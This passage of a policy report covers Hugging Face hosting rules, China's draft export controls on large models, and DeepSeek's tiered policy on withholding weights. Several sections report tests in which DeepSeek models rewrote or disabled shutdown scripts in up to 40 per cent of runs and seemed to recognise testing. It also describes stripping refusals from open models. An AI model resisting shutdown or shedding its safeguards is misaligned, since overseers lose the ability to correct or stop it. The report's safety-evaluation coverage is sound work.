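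Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears that repeated cyberattacks will force open platforms to restrict access. Clubic notes that allowing only verified members to publish would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. A registration rule aimed at the largest new models would spare most of them, since few amateurs can train a model close to the size of K3.

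Strict rules could also drive people to other hosts, some of which have already prepared for this. Pirate Face offers BitTorrent links to open models and advertises that nobody can take them down. LibreAGI, a members-only archive, gives people extra credit for sharing a model that has only one copy left. It also publishes enough information for others to rebuild its sharing network if the site disappears.

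LibreAGI is still tiny. Park (2026) counted 33 entries in its catalogue at the end of November, 23 of them abliterated models. Together the entries came to about 936 gigabytes, less than a single copy of K3. Every file must match one that has appeared in a public Hugging Face repository, so under its present rules LibreAGI could not accept a model that Hugging Face blocked before publication, but it could still host one that Hugging Face removed later.

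Banning only the stripped versions would do little to stop a skilled misuser if the original stayed online, because free tools can remove a small model's refusals in minutes. The ban would be more useful for a model as large as K3, because far fewer people have the hardware to alter it themselves.

The more promising duty would require hosts to hold very large new models for a short time before publication. A host can see a model's size from its files, so it could ask for misuse tests and give CAISI or UK AISI time to examine the weights, while ordinary uploads went through as usual. A developer that disliked the result could still publish elsewhere, but it would lose the most convenient route to its users. That loss would matter only if Hugging Face and ModelScope both applied the rule.

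## China's draft export controls on advanced models

A foreign host can take a model down only after its developer has uploaded it, and by then copies may already be elsewhere. The Chinese government can act before a model is uploaded, because DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are subject to its laws. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The ministries took comments until 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

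The catalogue dates from 2001. Companies may not export technologies it lists as banned and need a licence to export those it lists as restricted, as Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* explains. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contracts.

Officials had discussed controls on AI models with the industry months earlier, reportedly with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among others. A legal guide on Mondaq says the July talks concerned tiered controls on frontier models and covered model weights and core training data. The Commerce Ministry says it also consulted major companies before publishing the draft.

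### Banned and licensed technologies

The draft would ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences for 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table lists the main ones and also draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*.

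| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban |
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, above set technical thresholds | Ban |
| High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Ban |
| Certain systems for verifying whether media are genuine | Ban |
| Core technology of the largest or leading models | Licence |
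| Models trained on "important data" | Licence, with exceptions |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Designs for some AI chips and flash memory | Licence |

Chinese data law treats core data as more sensitive than important data. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The draft control on models trained on important data does not apply if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer meets other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing them. It also does not apply if the data were lawfully public.

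The ban on malicious-code technology covers tools that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether it would also cover a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking. If it did, the model's developer could not get a licence to publish the weights.

### One threshold or all three

For open weights, the most important item is the one on the core technology of large models. It covers weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods of making training and use more efficient. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

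- training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

Both the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, read the tests as alternatives. The Straits Times suggests otherwise, describing controls on models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place. The law firm reads the Chinese text as making training on important data a separate reason for control, so a model could need a licence because of its size alone.

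The compute threshold is the same as California's, and no Chinese model released by 20 October reaches it. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter test covers models that the compute test misses, such as Kimi K3, because it counts both active and inactive parameters. ChinaTalk lists three other Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

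DeepSeek and Z.ai had released nothing that large by October. Either could deliberately stay below the threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. That model could still qualify under the top-ten test, which is much vaguer. A model could rank in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a body to do the ranking. DeepSeek's popular models might qualify on use alone. A model could also need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest in the world, which is an odd result if the aim is to prevent misuse.

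### The registration duty

The ministries began collecting information before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, anyone who exports one of the 40 technologies has had to register the export with the Commerce Ministry first. The requirement also covers exports that had begun by then but were not complete. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

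Registration applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give a licence to use model weights as an example of licensing a technology for use abroad. They also stress that registering is different from obtaining an export licence, because the proposed bans and licence requirements are not yet in force.

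In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was undone after a Chinese security review. ChinaTalk expects that the rule on foreign ownership would require an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had already moved its headquarters abroad.

The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. A free worldwide release has no single recipient or destination, and no price. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. On 20 November, Akin said it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

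DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If the account is right, registration took less than a week. But ChinaTalk counted no model above 2 trillion parameters from either company, so the releases are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that large.

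The government can also stop a particular release without the new catalogue. Article 20 of China's Foreign Trade Law lets the Commerce Ministry, with approval from the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology outside the catalogue. The ministry is not known to have used this power on a model.

### Publishing a two-trillion-parameter model

If the draft became law in its present form, a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters would meet the parameter test. A laboratory in Hangzhou that had trained such a model would need a licence to release the weights publicly on Hugging Face if the upload counted as an export.

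Open-sourcing a model almost certainly counts as a technology export under China's rules. The regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside the country to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A laboratory could argue that giving away a file is none of these. But in its published answers on the draft controls, the Commerce Ministry lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that will get automatic licences, and it would not need a licence if it were not an export.

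The draft exempts technology that is already public, but these weights are not public until the laboratory uploads them. The laboratory might publish them first on ModelScope, Alibaba's repository, and then try to claim the exemption for a second upload to Hugging Face. Officials could reply that the first upload was itself an export, because people abroad can download from ModelScope too. The ministry's answers do not address this case.

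The laboratory would also have to check its training data. If it had used core data, the draft would ban the export and no licence would be available.

The laboratory would ordinarily apply to the commerce department of its province, Zhejiang, and the science authorities would review the technology. It would need a letter of intent before signing a contract and a licence afterwards, according to a 2025 guide on Mondaq. Under measures that the two ministries issued in 2009, reviewers consider whether an export would endanger national security and whether it fits China's trade, industrial and technology policies. International politics and the company's market share, fame and influence on public opinion may also matter, according to the guide. Outsiders cannot look up past decisions, and the guide says that companies have rarely applied for and received licences for restricted technology.

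None of these criteria specifically concerns refusal rates or tests of dangerous abilities, although an official worried about national security could ask for them.

This procedure is a poor fit for an open release, because the laboratory has nobody to negotiate or sign a contract with. An automatic licence would avoid the problem. The ministry says that exports under one could essentially go ahead as soon as the company files. If so, the reviewer might check little more than whether the laboratory had filled in the form properly.

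The laboratory could also supply the same model in other ways:

| How foreigners get the model | Is it an export of the model? | Licence under the draft | Who can run filters and ban users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's website, app or API | No | None | The laboratory |
| The laboratory's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic | The laboratory |
| Weights delivered to a foreign company | Yes | Ordinary | That company |
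| Weights published for everyone | Yes | Automatic | Whoever runs a copy |
| Weights that are already public | No | None | Whoever runs a copy |

The laboratory's own cloud is on the list because a transfer can be an export even if the technology stays within one company. In the Taipei Times article *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020), a Chinese trade professor made the same point about an earlier revision.

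The draft's treatment of model weights is nearly the opposite of what preventing misuse would require. A foreign bank that contracts for a model's weights would need an ordinary licence, while an open release would get an automatic one. Yet the laboratory knows who the bank is and could require it to keep logs, whereas any criminal with enough hardware could use an openly released model. The difference makes more sense as industrial policy, because a private deal may include unpublished source code and training methods that would help a competitor, while an open release attracts users and developers to Chinese technology.

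### Misuse, trade secrets and bargaining power

Preventing misuse is one of the draft's stated purposes. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that AI able to write and modify malicious code could, in the wrong hands, threaten China's security and "the shared security of humanity", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ban on such technology and the licence requirement for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery both fit that aim.

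The item on large models fits it less well. Its tests measure how big, costly or highly ranked a model is, so a harmless model could need a licence while a smaller one that builds exploits might not. ChinaTalk groups this item with those on chips and computing clusters, as controls that mainly protect intellectual property. Neither the ministry's answers nor the two law firms' analyses mention any duty to test a large model for misuse before exporting it.

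State media have been fairly open about the economic motive. The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to make Chinese companies leave China. It describes an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States. The new registration rule covers some of the ways a company could make such a move.

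China has used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list, which meant ByteDance might need Beijing's permission to include its algorithm in the sale. The ministry says the new draft targets no country. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia sees the draft as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

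The draft rule mainly protects Chinese technology, but it could also reduce misuse. If officials stopped Moonshot from publishing a much stronger successor to K3, foreigners could reach that model only through services such as Moonshot's own, where the company can apply safeguards. The draft would not require those safeguards, however, because it exempts websites, apps and APIs and leaves their protection to the developer.

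Attackers may also manage without the largest models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, according to an October statement by the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The controls do not cover weights that are already public, and ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

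### Whether Beijing will hold back open models

Open weights have brought Chinese companies users, trust and influence that they would struggle to get otherwise. ChinaTalk calls openness China's "secret sauce" in the AI race. Chinese models lead American ones in cumulative downloads, and the Commerce Ministry promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. Blocking exports of the best models would damage China's effort to win users and influence abroad, especially in poorer countries that cannot train their own.

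Events since October partly support the view that Beijing will keep allowing open releases. Besides the DeepSeek and MiniMax releases, Tencent published Hy4's weights five days after the consultation closed.

Other observers doubt that the process will stay so easy. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Colville also thought the new requirements could delay or prevent deals for foreign cloud companies to host the most capable Chinese models. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset.

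Some companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent did the same with Hy4. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the draft, which is plausible but hard to prove. Alibaba had kept some of its largest models closed before, and a closed model is easier to charge for. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared.

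The draft lets Beijing postpone the choice. Officials can approve almost every open release now, keep the influence those releases bring, and still refuse a model they consider too valuable or too dangerous. They would have their own reason to refuse one that was far better at hacking, because foreign attackers could use the published weights against Chinese networks too. The choice may come up often, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, all of which would need an export licence.

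A refusal would also affect foreign businesses that adopted Chinese weights to become less dependent on American suppliers. They could keep running the versions they had, but to use newer ones they would have to send their data to a service run by a Chinese company. That company could cut them off, much as Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off in June.

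## DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

On 3 December 2026, while Beijing was still deciding which models would need an export licence, DeepSeek published a 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. In it, DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights but sets out for the first time when it would keep a model's weights private.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a firmer promise in July, when he told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that DeepSeek would open even its most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*, an article based on Russian retellings of his remarks. He also reportedly said that he saw no benefit in ByteDance keeping its model closed. DeepSeek's promise to publish now has conditions, though the company has not named any model that it plans to withhold.

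### How the levels work

DeepSeek assesses each new model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models available through an API, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The model gets a separate level for each area, because a model that trails in general ability could still be among the best in one area, such as biology.

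| Level | How the model compares in that area | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Allowed after the usual assessment | Allowed after the usual assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the closed frontier | Needs a red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval | Also needs a test without service filters, and DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
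| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Needs a red-line analysis | Not allowed unless the analysis documents a margin of safety |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after safeguards and how far that risk is from the red line, the level of danger the company considers unacceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can delay the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

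DeepSeek must get approval from its internal AI science and technology ethics committee before releasing any weights at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it needs them, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

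DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, they record how severe and how likely each possible harm is, and how uncertain they are. They also record how much the release would add to existing danger, both alone and combined with other releases.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. Approval to offer a model through its website or API does not allow it to publish the weights, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to a model whose weights it considers too dangerous to publish. This makes sense for preventing misuse, because DeepSeek can still supervise its own service. It would also give DeepSeek a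 commercial reason to withhold its best model, since customers who could not download it would have to pay for access.

### Testing without the filters

Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect its online service. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that monitors frontier risks, recently tested V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's flagship, with and without the provider's filters. The model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews.

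DeepSeek's test switches off the filters, but a misuser can also remove the model's refusals. A model could therefore pass the test because it refuses dangerous requests, then have those refusals removed a few days after publication. OpenAI ran a harder test before releasing gpt-oss by training a copy of the model to be harmful.

The policy partly addresses this problem. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release. It also says it filters its training data. Only tests of an altered copy of the model could show whether the filtering covers enough dangerous material.

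### A model that equals the best open ones

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is as good at hacking as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, assumed here to be the strongest open model. DeepSeek's model trails the closed American models, and in the other three areas it is weaker than the best open ones. It would be L2 for hacking and L1 for everything else. Before publishing the weights, DeepSeek would have to do the red-line analysis, put strict safeguards in place, test the model without filters, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval.

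The committee would probably approve the release, because anyone can already download K3 and a second model with the same ability would add little danger. The policy would mainly produce a delay, a test and a written justification. These would still be useful, because most Chinese releases have come without any published safety result.

A different committee might stop the release, arguing that many similar models together make attacks cheaper and easier. DeepSeek's instruction to record the combined effect of releases allows this argument. But people intent on misuse could then use K3 instead.

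The levels also depend on what competitors do. The table uses CAISI's ExploitBench scores, in per cent, to show roughly how DeepSeek would classify a model of its own that scored 45, although DeepSeek would not rely on one benchmark.

| Best open model | Best closed model | Level of the DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| K3, 32 | GPT-5.5, 41 | L3 |
| K3, 32 | Mythos Preview, 57 | L2 |
| An invented rival, 50 | Mythos Preview, 57 | L1 |

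The model is equally capable in all three cases. The difference between L3 and L2 depends on whether DeepSeek counts Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. The model drops to L1 because another company has published a stronger one. DeepSeek could then release the model without the committee's approval.

A reasonable argument for comparing models this way is that withholding a model does little to stop an attacker who can already download a better one. For similar reasons, the EU's Code of Practice waives security duties for models weaker than a public one. This argument weakens over a series of releases, because each developer can point to the others' models to justify releasing its own, while the capability available to everyone keeps rising. Only a fixed limit would stop this, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical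 limits.

The strictest rule may also rarely apply. V4 Pro trailed the closed American models by months, and a successor would reach L3 only if it caught up with them in at least one risk area. Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma* (2026) reports that Concordia AI found the August version less dangerous than the leading open and closed models in every area it tested. That finding would have put V4 Pro at L1 in all of those areas, so the policy would not have required DeepSeek to withhold the weights of its own flagship.

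### Who can check the margin of safety

DeepSeek records the margin of safety internally and does not promise to publish the full analysis. It promises to release a statement with each model that confirms that the assessment took place, names the risk areas covered, summarises the results and explains the decision to release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, outsiders can compare its summary with tests by CAISI or UK AISI, but only after the weights are public. The summary might not reveal how close the committee thought the model was to a red line.

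Reports on the policy mention no penalty for breaking it. According to ChinaTechNews, the teams that assess risk must be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes people from the model and product teams, who have an interest in releasing their work. Liang owns 67.4 per cent of the company, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. A committee of his employees would find it difficult to withhold a model that he wanted to publish.

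Some outside checking has begun. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro 0813, but Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings and that the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia published the shutdown results, which suggests that this independence was real.

But the report appeared in late November, about three months after DeepSeek released the model, so it could not have influenced the decision to release it. No account of the new policy mentions a requirement to commission such a test before a release. Concordia also has a cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, and helped write the framework that DeepSeek cites for its red lines.

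A state body would be more independent of the company, but China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes was not set up for this work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represented the country in international discussions. In June 2025, the association did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently.

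### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so they cover DeepSeek's website and app there. Developing a model does not by itself bring a company under the rules, so DeepSeek does not fall under them just by uploading weights to Hugging Face for people abroad. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot from those weights, that company has a provider's duties under the rules.

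The measures deal mostly with what a service shows its users. Providers must prevent illegal content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Passing these checks does not show that a model would refuse to help with a serious attack.

In 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University built DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an altered version of DeepSeek's R1 model, to avoid harmful speech, politically sensitive material and incitement to crime. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of malicious request, but that its success rate against jailbreaks was only a little over 40 per cent.

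The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the concerns in DeepSeek's policy. TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards, published version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, this version is the first to formally warn that the most powerful models may bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown.

Version 2.0, published a year earlier, had added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also responded to the worldwide spread of open-source models and introduced a system for grading risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That version was non-binding guidance, and version 3.0 probably is too. Officials cannot fine DeepSeek merely for ignoring such guidance, although TC260 could later turn parts of it into technical standards that regulators use.

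Another Chinese rule may explain the committee. Under ethics-review measures that took effect in December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI must set up a science and technology ethics committee with at least seven members and a chair. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and almost the same name. But the measures also require members from outside the organisation, and the reported description of DeepSeek's committee mentions outside experts only as occasional guests.

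### Whether EU law influenced the policy

The wording of DeepSeek's policy is close to that of European law. "Systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities" are terms from the AI Act. The policy's title includes "systemic risk", and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that the policy concerns risks from models' high-impact, dual-use capabilities. Its four risk areas also match the four in the EU's Code of Practice, except that DeepSeek omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

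DeepSeek also had a practical reason to prepare for the AI Act. V4-Pro was close to the European compute threshold, so a slightly larger successor would probably cross it. The Commission had also begun sending Chinese companies requests for information, and a written policy would help DeepSeek answer questions about how it manages risk.

But DeepSeek has not signed the Code, and it is not known to have linked the policy to the AI Act. Similar lists of dangers appear in American companies' safety frameworks. In China, Concordia AI put "systemic risk" in the title of its report on V4 Pro a week before DeepSeek used the phrase. The report covered the same dangers, with biology and chemistry as separate areas. DeepSeek could therefore have picked up European terms from Chinese safety researchers, without any pressure from Brussels.

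IT之家 adds that DeepSeek treats "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" as synonyms, which suggests that it was not using the European phrase as a precise legal term. The similarities between the policy and the European texts make it likely that the policy's writers knew those texts, but they are much weaker evidence that European law caused DeepSeek to adopt the policy. The case for direct influence would be stronger if DeepSeek appointed a representative under the AI Act, signed the Code or notified the Commission of a model.

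### Explanations closer to home

The three levels resemble an approach that was already taking shape in Beijing. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described a plan under which companies would release basic abilities freely, submit frontier abilities to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China. DeepSeek's levels also allow free release at the bottom, require a review in the middle and restrict publication at the top. The match is imperfect because DeepSeek could still offer an L3 model to foreigners through its own service.

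The draft export controls gave DeepSeek another reason to act, because a laboratory that already reviews its own releases can tell officials that it does not need stricter supervision. But the draft's criteria are a model's size, compute and ranking, whereas DeepSeek assesses dangerous abilities, so an L1 model could still need an export licence.

Political attention to the subject had also increased. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* reports that President Xi urged officials in July to "improve measures to guard against loss of control". It adds that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. Officials may have wanted companies to be more careful but not to stop publishing weights, and DeepSeek's policy would suit both aims.

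Talks with the United States may also have influenced the policy. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. A published policy from China's best-known laboratory could help Chinese negotiators argue that their companies take the dangers seriously. No public evidence shows that the negotiators asked for one, and the policy is not reported to include a commitment to share test results with Americans.

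The behaviour of DeepSeek's own models may have mattered too. In October, before Concordia's report, the Beijing company Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. After being warned that it would be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown program in 39 per cent of tests, according to Ynet. The figure fell to 2 per cent when testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

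These results explain why DeepSeek included loss of control, but not why it published the policy when it did. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had already carried out a frontier risk evaluation and kept it private. If so, the company was worried about such risks more than a year before it told the public how it would handle them.

DeepSeek's willingness to publish is what changed in 2026, so explanations involving an outside audience, such as regulators, customers or investors, fit the timing better than a sudden discovery about the models. Beijing is probably the most important audience, because it can stop a release and its emerging approach resembles DeepSeek's levels. Investors are another, since Ynet reports that DeepSeek had recently raised about $15 billion. A wish to reassure European officials may also have influenced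 the vocabulary and the decision to publish.

### Limits at other Chinese laboratories

Other Chinese developers have also become more careful, but in different ways. Some reduce what a published model can do, while others delay releasing the weights or keep them private.

| Developer | Recent step | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Sets conditions for publishing weights | No outside approval, and the levels depend on competitors |
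| Tencent | Removed hacking material from Hy4's training data and commissioned outside reviews | A user can add the missing material through further training |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced offensive hacking ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro | The original K3 remains public |
| Alibaba | Reduced offensive hacking ability in an advanced model and kept its latest flagship Qwen closed | No published rule like DeepSeek's is known |
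| Z.ai | Worked on a risk framework with Concordia AI and delayed GLM-5.4's weights | It has not publicly said what would make it cancel a release |

Tencent went further than DeepSeek in one respect. In early November, before publishing Hy4's weights, it had the model assessed by two companies, the Israeli-American start-up Alice and Beijing's Fangcun AI, according to Báo Mới. Their results could in principle have changed the release, whereas Concordia's report on V4 Pro came too late to affect that model's release. Tencent chose the reviewers, and it is unclear whether they could have blocked the release.

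Unlike DeepSeek's approach, reducing a model's hacking ability lets the developer still publish the weights, and most lawful users, except network defenders, keep the abilities they want. But the benefit is hard to judge from a company's announcement. UK AISI could test Hy4 on the same exploit tasks as K3, then retrain a copy on hacking material to see how quickly the ability returns.

Alibaba seems to decide which model weights to release by model size. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), Alibaba kept its flagship closed but released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, at about the time DeepSeek published its policy. This practice would keep Alibaba's most capable systems away from people who want to alter them, but it could equally be a commercial decision, so it is weak evidence of concern about misuse.

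DeepSeek's policy would make the company's reasons easier to assess, because it commits DeepSeek to explaining each release. There is no reported commitment to explain a decision to withhold weights. If DeepSeek offered its next flagship model only through its API, outsiders would need that explanation to tell whether it withheld the weights because the committee found a serious danger or because the company expected to make more money.
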